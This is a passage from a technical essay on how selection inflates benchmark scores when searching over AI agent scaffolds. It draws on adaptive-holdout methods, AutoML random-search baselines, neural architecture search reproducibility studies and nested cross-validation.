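If the same tasks are hard for every scaffold, an easy set raises every score together and does not affect which scaffold wins. But real scaffolds have different strengths, and a set with many security tasks favours one that is good at security work. Part of the task-sampling noise therefore does affect the choice, and the winner's score can fall by more than 6.3 points on new tasks. Rerunning the winner on the old tasks would not reveal this part of the bias, only the part due to luck in the original run. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found such luck when searched scaffolds scored lower on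 a second run.

Measurements by Viakhirev and colleagues suggest how much it helps to test every candidate on the same tasks. They compared eight ways of prompting one small model on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When all eight prompting methods were tested on the same 64 questions, the best score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each was tested on its own eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Using eight times as many questions per method would alone reduce the noise by a factor of only 2.8, so much of the remaining improvement probably comes from testing every method on equally difficult questions.

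### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

The bias $s\,m_k$ is an average. Sometimes a developer wants a guarantee, and Hoeffding's inequality provides one for a single scaffold: on $n$ random tasks, the chance that its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ scaffolds, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this inequality. Setting $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to an acceptable failure rate $\delta$ and solving for the error gives

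$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50 scaffolds, 89 tasks and a 5% chance that the bound fails, $\varepsilon$ is about 21 points. A single scaffold would have a bound of 14 points, so the other 49 add only 7, because $k$ appears inside a logarithm. The number of tasks matters much more. Reducing the bound to 5 points for 50 scaffolds would take about 1,500 tasks.

The bound is twice the larger bias in the example and more than three times the smaller one, for two reasons. First, it covers the largest error among all 50 scores, in either direction, in 95% of cases, whereas the bias is the average error of the winning score. Second, it has to hold for any success rate and any overlap between the scaffolds. Fifty copies of a scaffold that always behaved identically would share a single error, so choosing among them would add no bias, yet the formula would still give 21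 points. A loose bound is therefore of little use for estimating the size of the bias.

### Searches that read earlier scores

The bound requires that the candidates not depend on the results, a condition that scaffold search breaks. The 89 tasks are a random sample for judging a scaffold written in advance. But suppose a retry rule helps a scaffold pass three borderline tasks by luck, and the meta-agent builds its next ten scaffolds around that rule. Those ten depend on the results from these tasks, so the tasks are no longer a random sample for judging them.

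*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one way to correct the bound, by counting everything the search could have produced. Suppose the meta-agent reads only the total scores of ten earlier scaffolds. Each score has 90 possible values, from 0 to 89 tasks solved, so even with its own random choices fixed, the meta-agent could write up to $90^{10}$ different scaffolds next. Replacing $k$ with that number raises the bound from 21 points to 52. Meta-agents that read complete logs receive far more information than ten scores, and for them the bound is too loose to rule out an error of any size.

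Dwork and colleagues also simulated the problem on random data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and split them equally into a training set and a holdout. They assigned the labels by coin flip, so nothing could predict them better than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves, then combined the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data, even though the analyst had used the holdout only to check each attribute, which looks like good practice.

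Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops that resemble scaffold search. Small Qwen models wrote four versions of their own instructions per round, and a version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. With 16 selection questions, the selection scores overstated the gain from rewrites accepted in the first round by an average of 9.1 points, and their version of the expected-maximum formula predicted 9.0. The formula was much less accurate within single settings, where it was off by 4 to 6 points.

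The first round shows the effect of selection alone, because no earlier decision has used those questions. As the loops went on, the excess grew to 13.6 points. The rewriting model never saw the 16 questions, since its examples of failures came from a separate pool, so the extra bias came only from decisions to keep or discard its rewrites. With 256 questions instead of 16, the excess was 1.7 points.

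### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A developer could avoid the problem by using new tasks for every decision, but tasks are expensive. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, instead limits how much each answer reveals. Applied to scaffolds, it would work like this:

```
for each scaffold h:
    a = score of h on the search set
    b = score of h on the holdout
    if a and b differ by less than a slightly random threshold:
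        return a
    else:
        return b plus random noise, and subtract 1 from the budget
stop when the budget is 0
```

When a scaffold's scores on the search set and the holdout agree, the search receives only the fact that they agree. It receives a number from the holdout only when the scaffold has overfitted the search set, and noise in that number hides the result on any single task. In the simulation with coin-flip labels, this prevented the false 63% score. In theory, the number of candidates a holdout can check grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly the square of that size.

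That guarantee is of little use for a benchmark with 89 tasks. With the constants in the proof, answering 50 queries to within 10 points would require more than a million holdout tasks, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiments.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They first showed how easily a team could exploit exact scores. The team submits random answer sheets, keeps those that get at least half the answers right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined sheet scores well on the leaderboard but does no better than chance on new questions. After $k$ submissions on a test of $n$ questions, the gap between its leaderboard score and its true accuracy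 grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the gap for candidates fixed in advance grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

The Ladder reports a new score only when it is a clear improvement:

```
best = 0
for each scaffold h:
    b = score of h on the holdout
    if b > best + margin:
        best = b, rounded to a multiple of the margin
    return best
```

With a margin of 5 points, the reported score can rise at most about 20 times, so the only feedback from most submissions is that they did not beat the leader by that margin. This leaves far fewer possible search histories, and the counting argument applies again. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves this to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness. But with 89 tasks and 50 scaffolds, Blum and Hardt's guarantee still allows an error of more than 70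 points, whatever the margin.

Both methods are more useful as advice about which evaluation feedback to hide from the search. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild in practice because people check only whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best, in effect running the Ladder by hand. A meta-agent that opens every log uses much more feedback than that.

Requiring clear improvements can also discard real ones. Hu and Tang replaced the rule "keep if better" with a standard significance test. On one question-classification task, this lost 7.4 points of real improvement with their smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because the test rejected useful rewrites along with lucky ones.

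### Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks

Most claims about scaffolds concern a difference between two scores. For scaffolds $A$ and $B$, the variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_A, \hat p_B).$$

If the scaffolds attempt separate sets of tasks, the covariance of their scores is zero. If they attempt the same tasks, it is usually positive, because both tend to fail the hard ones. Miller shows that the covariance then equals $\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$, which reflects only the shared difficulty of the tasks. Pairing the scores by task cannot remove the luck in each attempt, because that luck is independent.

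In the 89-task example, the difference in score between two equally good scaffolds has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 4.9 \approx 6.9$ points if they run on separate tasks. If they run on the same tasks, and the same 25 are uncertain for both, it is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.8 \approx 4.0$ points. Pairing removes two-thirds of the variance without any extra runs, and separate sets would have to be three times as large to match this. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why ranking close candidates is more reliable on shared tasks. Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder also bases its margin on the paired difference, setting it at one standard error.

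Attempting each task five times reduces the remaining standard error in the example to 1.8 points, about the size of Meta-Harness's 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA.

Pairing does not remove selection bias, which affects even a loop that tests one new scaffold at a time. Suppose the new scaffold is truly 4 points worse than the current one, and the difference has a standard error of 4 points. The new scaffold will still win about one comparison in six. Hu and Tang calculate that when it wins, it will look about 2 points better on average, so the developer will adopt it and record a small gain even though true performance has fallen by 4 points.

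### The size of the true gain

All these formulas start from the candidates' true quality and predict their scores. Developers have the scores and want the true quality, and for that they need to know how much the candidates really differ. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of $g$ around their average. In Hu and Tang's model, the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate divides into

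$$\text{true lead} = m_k\,\frac{g^2}{\sqrt{g^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{luck} = m_k\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{g^2+s^2}}.$$

For 50 candidates on the fixed 89 tasks, with rerun noise of 2.8 points, this gives:

| True spread $g$ | Apparent lead | True lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 3 points | 9.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 6 points | 14.9 | 12.2 | 2.7 |

Theory does not give the value of $g$, which depends on the meta-agent, the model and the tasks. Developers can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the candidates' scores. Hu and Tang found that this correction works well on average but is imprecise for a single run.

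Even a perfect estimate would give only the winner's lead over the average candidate, and the average candidate may be worse than the scaffold the search started from. The winner can therefore be far ahead of the other candidates but no better than the original scaffold. After the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's runs, only 4% to 39% of new instructions, depending on the setting, beat the instruction they were meant to replace.

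In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question of which candidate looked best from the more useful question of how well the winner of a complete rerun of the search, with the same budget, would do on fresh tasks. Their method takes a final shortlist and a separate pool of tasks, repeatedly splits the pool, and uses one part to choose a winner and the other to score it. The resulting confidence intervals are valid for that shortlist but don't account for the chance that another run of the search would have produced a different one.

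Fresh tasks remove the selection bias, but small sets of them leave a lot of noise. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used 36 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks for its automated search and kept 53 for the test. A score of 70% on 53 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Hu and Tang checked their own loops by scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

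## What AutoML learned from random search and equal compute

AutoML researchers tested whether their searches achieved more than luck and computation alone by comparing them with a simple control. They drew candidates at random, used as much computation on them as the search had used, and kept the best. The results, mostly from 2012 to 2021, were mixed. Several well-known searches barely beat random draws, but the best methods for a related problem needed less than a hundredth as many trials as random search.

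### Random draws against a grid

The early work concerned hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training a model, such as the number of units in a layer or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Researchers usually tuned them by grid search, picking a few values for each setting and trying every combination. With four values for each of seven settings, that takes 16,384 trials.

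In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) proposed drawing every setting at random instead of from a grid. Suppose the learning rate matters a lot and a second setting hardly matters. In nine trials, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, three times each, while random search tests nine.

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search on eight image datasets, most of them variants of handwritten digits. They and three colleagues had earlier published grid searches on these datasets, averaging 100 trials each. Over the same seven settings, random search did as well or better with eight trials. They then added options for preprocessing the images, many of them harmful. Random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, but with 64 or more it found better networks than it had in the smaller space. A statistical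 model fitted to the trials suggested that only one to four of the seven settings mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between datasets, so nobody could have designed an efficient grid in advance.

The chance of success is easy to calculate. If a fraction $q$ of the space is good enough, $T$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^T$, so

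$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-q)^T.$$

Sixty random draws ($T = 60$) have a $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$ chance of landing at least once in the best 5% of the space ($q = 0.05$), however many settings it has. Reaching the best 1% with the same probability takes 299 draws. But the best 5% of a poor space may still be poor, and the search has to pick out the good draw using a noisy score.

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 settings in these experiments. Experts had tuned them using a mixture of grids and judgement, with an average of 41 trials per dataset. With 128 random trials, Bergstra and Bengio found a worse network than the experts had on three datasets, an equally good one on four and a better one on one. Bergstra and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, had already called random search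 unreliable for these networks and got significantly better results from methods that use earlier scores to choose the next trial. Bergstra and Bengio therefore recommended random search as the baseline that such adaptive methods should beat.

### Architecture search at equal cost

By 2018 the popular problem in AutoML was neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program chooses a network's operations and how they connect. The first NAS methods trained every candidate in full and used thousands of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). Two later methods, ENAS and DARTS, needed only a few. Both rely on weight sharing, in which all candidates use one set of weights, so the program can score a candidate without training it from scratch. ENAS uses reinforcement learning to propose architectures, while DARTS blends all the possible operations and gradually adjusts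 the blend.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noted that the published random baselines had received little computation. ENAS had been compared with one random architecture, and DARTS with eight on one benchmark and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar reran the comparison in DARTS's search space, giving random search roughly as much computation as DARTS used. The benchmarks were Penn Treebank (PTB), where a model predicts the next word and is scored by perplexity (lower is better), and CIFAR-10, where it sorts small photographs into ten classes.

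Li and Talwalkar tested two kinds of random search. One uses early stopping: it trains many random architectures for a single pass over the data, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to 300 passes. It tried more than 300 architectures in 2 GPU days on PTB and more than 700 in 9 GPU days on CIFAR-10. The other uses weight sharing: each training step updates the shared weights through one random architecture. After training, the search scores thousands of new random architectures with those weights and keeps the best. They ran this second search four times, trained the four winners from scratch and took the best one to the final evaluation.

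| Method | PTB perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from DARTS's developers | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, as rerun by DARTS's developers | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing, first run | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| The same with new random seeds | 56.5 | 2.92% (average of all six runs) |

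DARTS still beat random search with early stopping, but its lead fell from 3.5 points of perplexity to 0.5 on PTB, and from 0.51 percentage points to 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Most of the apparent advantage on PTB, and half of it on CIFAR-10, had come from giving the baseline too little compute.

Li and Talwalkar also write that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. This is a bit generous to random search, which was about level on PTB and slightly behind on CIFAR-10. On PTB, ENAS's published score is 0.1 better, although they could not reproduce it. On CIFAR-10, they compare ENAS's 2.89% error with 2.85%, the best of ten training runs of their own architecture, but the average of those runs was 3.03%.

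Random search did best with weight sharing, and its PTB score beat every earlier NAS method. However, a second run with new random seeds was a full point worse, a drop larger than the 0.4-point lead over DARTS. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted their method's settings in several steps until it matched the leaders, and on CIFAR-10 they used test error to decide which architecture to take forward, so their random search also involved some selection. The experiment does show that ENAS's and DARTS's elaborate ways of choosing architectures added little, if anything, to random draws scored with shared weights.

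Li and Talwalkar then checked 12 papers on new NAS methods that had appeared at the three main machine learning conferences since 2018. None could be reproduced exactly, because although half came with code for the search, none included the random seeds. Ten of the 12 reported only the performance of the best architecture, presumably from a single search. Such a result can be fragile. When Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times on CIFAR-10 and trained the best architecture from each run from scratch, the one that performed best after 100 passes over the data performed worst after 600.

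### Search space, training recipe and search

A search method can tie with random draws because it searches badly or because nearly every architecture in the search space is good. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish these explanations. They ran each method ten times with different seeds, trained the ten winners in full, and compared their average performance with that of randomly drawn architectures trained in the same way. This baseline is easier to beat than Li and Talwalkar's, because a single random draw is on average much worse than the best of several hundred.

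On PTB, the random architectures averaged a perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, a method that learns to predict an architecture's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat random sampling by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of them significantly outperformed random sampling, but by their own significance tests, ENAS and NAO had small leads on CIFAR-10 that would rarely arise by chance.

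NAS-Bench-101 made it possible to check whether better architectures existed. It is a tabular benchmark that lists the accuracies of 423,624 small image networks that had already been trained, so anyone can look up where a search's choice ranks. The best network in the table scores 95.06%, and the average is 90.93%. Over ten runs each, the best networks that NAO, DARTS and ENAS found scored 93.33%, 93.02% and 92.54%. All three searches therefore missed better networks, and even the best result was 1.73 percentage points below the top of the table.

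Yu and colleagues also give each method a probability of beating random search: 0.62 for NAO, 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS. Each figure is the chance that ten random draws would all rank below the method's best architecture from ten runs. It equals $(1-r/N)^{10}$, where $r$ is that architecture's rank and $N$ is the size of the table. Even NAO's modest success did not come from its learning, because its final choice was always one of the random architectures it started with.

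Weight sharing was the cause. Yu and colleagues compared the ranking that shared weights produced with the true ranking. On NAS-Bench-101, the correlation implies that shared weights put two architectures in the right order about 60% of the time. In a small language-model space with 32 architectures, they did no better than chance. When Yu and colleagues replaced the shared-weight scores with the true accuracies from the table, the probability of beating ten random draws rose to 0.92 for NAO and 0.90 for ENAS. This is good evidence that accurate feedback helps a guided search, but the budgets were not matched. Each guided run used the true accuracies of other architectures to make its choice, and a random search with about 83 look-ups would have an even chance of matching NAO's best result.

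Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much the training recipe contributed. They took eight NAS methods and five image datasets. For each pair they drew eight random architectures from the method's own search space, ran the search eight times, trained all 16 networks with the same recipe, and calculated

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}.$$

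The relative improvement $RI$ ranged from −3.4% to +2.9% and was negative in 13 of the 40 cases. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the average random architecture on all five datasets. One of the eight CIFAR-10 cases was negative, compared with 12 of the 32 cases on the other datasets. Developers had tuned most of the methods on CIFAR-10, so the search programs themselves may have overfitted that dataset.

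Most of the accuracy that readers had credited to architecture search came from training recipes written by people. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from any search was 0.69 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then kept the architectures random and changed only the training, adding longer training, wider networks and tricks such as blanking out patches of the images. These changes raised accuracy by more than 3 points. With all of them, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

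The search space also contained few bad architectures. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from DARTS's space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately worse set lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Experts had already fixed the overall structure, which accounted for most of the performance.

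Retraining 32 architectures with a second random seed changed their accuracy by an average of 0.13 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.12. With that error, about a quarter of the best architecture's 0.53-point lead is luck, according to the formula for dividing a winner's lead into quality and luck. The other 0.4 points would be a real difference in quality, but a small one compared with the 3 points from the recipe.

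### Scores at a stated budget

Which method does better may also depend on how many trials each one gets. To address this, Lucic and colleagues (2018) estimated the best score to expect from a budget of $n$ trials in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a large comparison of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. They repeatedly drew $n$ of the finished trials at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged the best scores from these draws. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) lists the paper among several studies in which competing methods turned out to be roughly equal, even to simple baselines.

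Dodge and colleagues replaced the resampling with an exact formula. Let $\hat P(V \le v)$ be the share of finished trials that scored $v$ or less. The reasoning behind the expected maximum $m_k$, with the observed scores in place of a bell curve, then gives the expected validation performance as

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n - \hat P(V<v)^n\right).$$

The formula requires no extra runs, because the trials from one random search are enough to draw the whole curve from $n=1$ upwards.

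In an invented example, methods A and B have ten trials each. Five of A's trials scored 68 and five scored 72. Eight of B's scored 60 and two scored 80. The formula gives $72 - 4\times 0.5^n$ for A and $80 - 20\times 0.8^n$ for B.

| Trials $n$ | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 71.0 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run two trials, and B is better for someone who can run eight. A developer who compared eight trials of B with one trial of A would report a gain of 6.6 points, but the gain would be only 4.6 points if A also got eight trials.

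Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. When rating film reviews on a five-point scale, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had a higher expected score than a neural network if each got fewer than 10 trials, but a lower one after that. In a comparison of ways to use pretrained word representations, the winner changed between budgets of two hours, one day and ten days. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of hyperparameter trials.

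Counting trials is only one way to match budgets. In the film-review experiment, one trial of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, and one trial of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. Ten trials of the network took as long as about 250 of the simpler method. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any comparison can be entirely fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience went into choosing the range of each setting. But if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change which method wins.

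The formula's estimates tend to be too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. It allows the same trial to count twice, so it misses the best ones too often. In the example, four different trials out of B's ten miss both 80s one time in three, which gives an expected best score of 73.3 rather than 71.8. Tang and colleagues derive an unbiased replacement, but neither version removes selection bias.

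### Where guided search won

The clearest success for guided search came from a contest that gave every program the same number of trials and ranked them on hidden problems. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on this contest, the black-box optimization challenge at NeurIPS 2020. Each of 65 teams submitted a program that suggests hyperparameter settings and sees only the resulting scores. The program got 128 trials on each problem, in 16 rounds of eight suggestions. Each problem combined a standard model, a real dataset and a measure of error. For the final ranking, the organisers used 60 problems that no team had seen. They gave each program a single final scoring, averaged over many runs to reduce the effect of luck.

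On the challenge's scale, 0 is the average result of a single random guess and 100 is the best known result. Random search with 128 trials scored 75.8, and the winning program, from Huawei, scored 93.5. Random search would have needed about 15,500 trials, 121 times as many, to reach 93.5. Li and Talwalkar had recommended this measure, the "multiple of random search". 61 of the 65 teams beat random search.

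All of the top 20 programs used a surrogate, a model fitted to the scores so far, to choose the next settings. In Bayesian optimization, the most common method, the surrogate also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, so the program can divide its trials between settings that look good and settings whose scores are uncertain. The evolutionary packages OpenTuner and pycma also used earlier scores, but random search needed only 1.2 and 1.7 times as many trials to match them at their default settings. It needed 21.5 times as many to match TuRBO, the best of the packages the organisers provided, also at its default settings. NVIDIA's team came second by taking half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another public package.

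The conditions favoured guided search. A hyperparameter space has few dimensions, neighbouring settings usually give similar results, and 128 scores are enough to learn its shape. The score was also the real objective, not an approximation like the scores obtained with shared weights. The challenge is limited as evidence about overfitting because, although the programs had to work on new problems, they were judged on each one by the validation score they achieved, not by how the tuned model then did on fresh data. Turner and colleagues showed that guided search was better at raising a given score, which is useful only if the score is sound.

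Guided search had successes in architecture search too. Regularized evolution keeps a population of architectures, repeatedly copies a good one with a small random change, and discards the oldest member instead of the worst, so an architecture with one lucky score cannot stay forever. *KNAS* (2021) includes both regularized evolution and random search among the standard baselines. Ying and colleagues, who built NAS-Bench-101, found that regularized evolution overtook random search on their table, where every score comes from training the network. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, concludes that random search can find any architecture given enough computation but is less efficient than heuristic search.

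*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) reports a similar result for networks that label every pixel of an image. Twenty architectures from a trained search program scored reliably higher than 20 random ones, both after the short training used during the search and after longer training. The short and long training also ranked the architectures similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 for the program's architectures and 0.90 for the random ones. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the search program, but it fits the pattern in Yu and colleagues' experiment that guidance helps when the scores behind it are accurate.

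The challenge also unintentionally tested the value of prior knowledge. For the official ranking, the organisers replaced the names of the settings with labels such as P1 and P2. They later reran all the programs with the real names visible. Programs that could use the names started from values that had worked on similar problems. Several of these improved greatly, and one, from the AutoML.org team, won the second ranking. The performance of programs that ignored the names did not change significantly.

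### From network architectures to scaffolds

A language model that writes scaffolds always has this kind of prior knowledge, so "random" means something different for it than in AutoML. Random search in AutoML draws from a space that someone has written down. In the PTB experiments, an architecture has eight nodes, each of which takes an earlier node as input and applies one of four operations. That makes $8! \times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, possible architectures, and a program can sample them uniformly.

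Nothing like this exists for scaffolds, because a scaffold can be any program, and almost every random string of characters would fail to run. A random-search baseline for scaffolds has to use independent drafts written by a model. The model's training data covers retries, voting and memory files, so each draft builds on years of other people's experiments. Random search in AutoML also uses prior knowledge, but far less than a capable model supplies. Experts choose the ranges, and in the 2020 challenge the random baseline drew some settings on a logarithmic scale that the organisers had picked.

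A tie between scaffold search and independent drafts would therefore show only that the loop added little to what the meta-agent could write at the first attempt. It would not show that scaffolds are unimportant, just as the strength of random architectures in DARTS's space did not show that any network would perform well. Both the drafts and the searched scaffold could be far better than the scaffold people had been using. That improvement matters to someone who wants to know what a model can do, whichever method produced it, but someone paying for the search would care more about how it compares with random search.

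As in the earlier calculation with 60 draws, 60 independent drafts have a 95% chance of including one from the best 5%, but here that means the best 5% of what this meta-agent writes when given this prompt. If it never writes a scaffold that keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves, another thousand drafts may not help, but reading the log of one failed run might. Scaffold search has an advantage here over the programs in the 2020 challenge, which received one number per trial, because many meta-agents can read why a run failed. That should make guidance more useful per trial, and Lee and colleagues' large loss when they withheld the logs suggests that it does, though logs also give the search more to overfit.

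In other respects, scaffolds are harder to search. A small change in a learning rate usually has a small effect, but changing one line can break a scaffold, so there is less reason to expect scaffolds similar to a good one to be good too. The searches are also shorter, with 6 to 109 candidates in the developers' reports compared with 128 trials per problem in the challenge. The scores are noisier as well. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the choice of images gives a network with 97% accuracy a standard error of about 0.17 points. For 89 agent tasks, rerun noise alone can be nearly 3 points. Yu and colleagues' result with shared weights suggests that a loop that often misjudges which of two scaffolds is better can lose most of the benefit of learning from scores.

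The counterpart of the training recipe is everything outside the search that still affects the score, such as the time limit, the number of attempts and the choice of model. Researchers can easily copy Yang and colleagues' control by running the independent drafts and the searched scaffold under identical conditions, then reporting both the average draft score and the best one. The average indicates how good the meta-agent's drafts are before selection, and the best draft's lead over it shows how much selection adds, provided that fresh runs confirm the best score.

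Matching budgets needs more care than it did in AutoML, where training the candidates usually took far more computation than proposing them. If both searches try the same number of candidates, a meta-agent that reads long logs uses more computation, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but if both have the same total budget, random search can try more candidates. Both comparisons are informative, and a curve of expected performance against budget can show them together. Dodge and colleagues' formula applies only to independent candidates, and those in a guided search depend on one another, so each point on the guided search's curve requires several complete runs.

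## How much choosing on held-out data inflated results in machine learning

Matching budgets makes a comparison between searches fair, but the winner of each search is still picked for its high score. Machine learning researchers have measured how much this selection inflates results, mostly in hyperparameter tuning. Some found inflation larger than the differences between competing algorithms. Others examined benchmarks after years of heavy use and found very little inflation.

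### Two hyperparameters and a few hundred examples

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) reports experiments with kernel ridge regression, a classifier that labels a new example by its similarity to the training examples. The simple version has two hyperparameters, which control how smooth the boundary between classes is and how quickly similarity fades with distance. A more flexible version has a separate distance setting for each input feature. Cawley and Talbot tuned both versions by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and, for each part in turn, trains on the others and measures the error on that part.

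They first tuned the flexible version on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, for which they could calculate the true error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout tuning. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted chance patterns in the 64 examples.

The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. It had a better cross-validation score on 11 of 13 benchmark datasets, but a higher test error on eight of those 11. On heart disease data with 13 features and 170 training examples, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

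Cawley and Talbot then measured how much a common shortcut understates the simple version's error. The shortcut is to tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then run cross-validation with the chosen values. Each model is still tested on examples outside its training data, but those examples have already influenced the hyperparameters. The shortcut made the error look lower on all 13 datasets, by a median of 0.2 percentage points and by as much as 1.2 on breast cancer data.

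These numbers are small, but the differences researchers want to detect are also small. On the breast cancer data, three properly tested classifiers were within 0.22 points of one another. On seven of the 13 datasets, the inflation from the shortcut was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three classifiers.

Inflation also doesn't affect every method equally. Another popular shortcut reuses the median hyperparameters from five early tuning runs. On five datasets, it benefited kernel ridge regression significantly more than a competing classifier. The shortcut helped most when the tuning score was noisiest. Similarly, comparing scaffold searches by each search's own reported score could favor the one that overfits most.

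### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and repeat it for every test. This is nested cross-validation, and with ten parts it works as follows:

```
split the data into 10 parts
for each part P:
    rest     = the other 9 parts
    settings = the values with the lowest cross-validation error on rest
    model    = train on rest with settings
    error[P] = error of model on P
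report the average of the 10 errors
```

The examples in P don't influence the model or its hyperparameters, so the error on P is free of selection bias. Each of the ten rounds may choose different hyperparameter values, so the average error describes the whole tuning procedure rather than one final model.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this would mean running ten complete scaffold searches, each using about 80 tasks, and testing each resulting scaffold on the nine or so tasks its search had not used. Each search would lose only a tenth of the tasks, which would lessen Lee and colleagues' concern that holding tasks back would weaken their search too much. The drawbacks are that the search must be run ten times and that the resulting score would measure the search method, not the particular scaffold a developer wants to publish.

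### Overtuning in hyperparameter searches

A search can also choose a worse candidate than one it had already found. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the candidate with the best validation score so far. If $e_t$ is the true error of the incumbent after $t$ trials, overtuning and relative overtuning are

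$$\text{ot}_t = e_t - \min_{t' \le t} e_{t'}, \qquad \widetilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{e_1 - \min_{t' \le t} e_{t'}}.$$

Suppose the first candidate has a true error of 30%, a later incumbent reaches 24%, and the final one has 26%. Overtuning is 2 percentage points, and relative overtuning is $2/6 \approx 0.33$, so the search lost a third of its gain. If the final error were 31%, relative overtuning would be $7/6 \approx 1.17$, and the developer would have done better to keep the first candidate. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

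Selection bias can occur without overtuning. For example, a validation score may be 5 points too high even when the search picked its best candidate.

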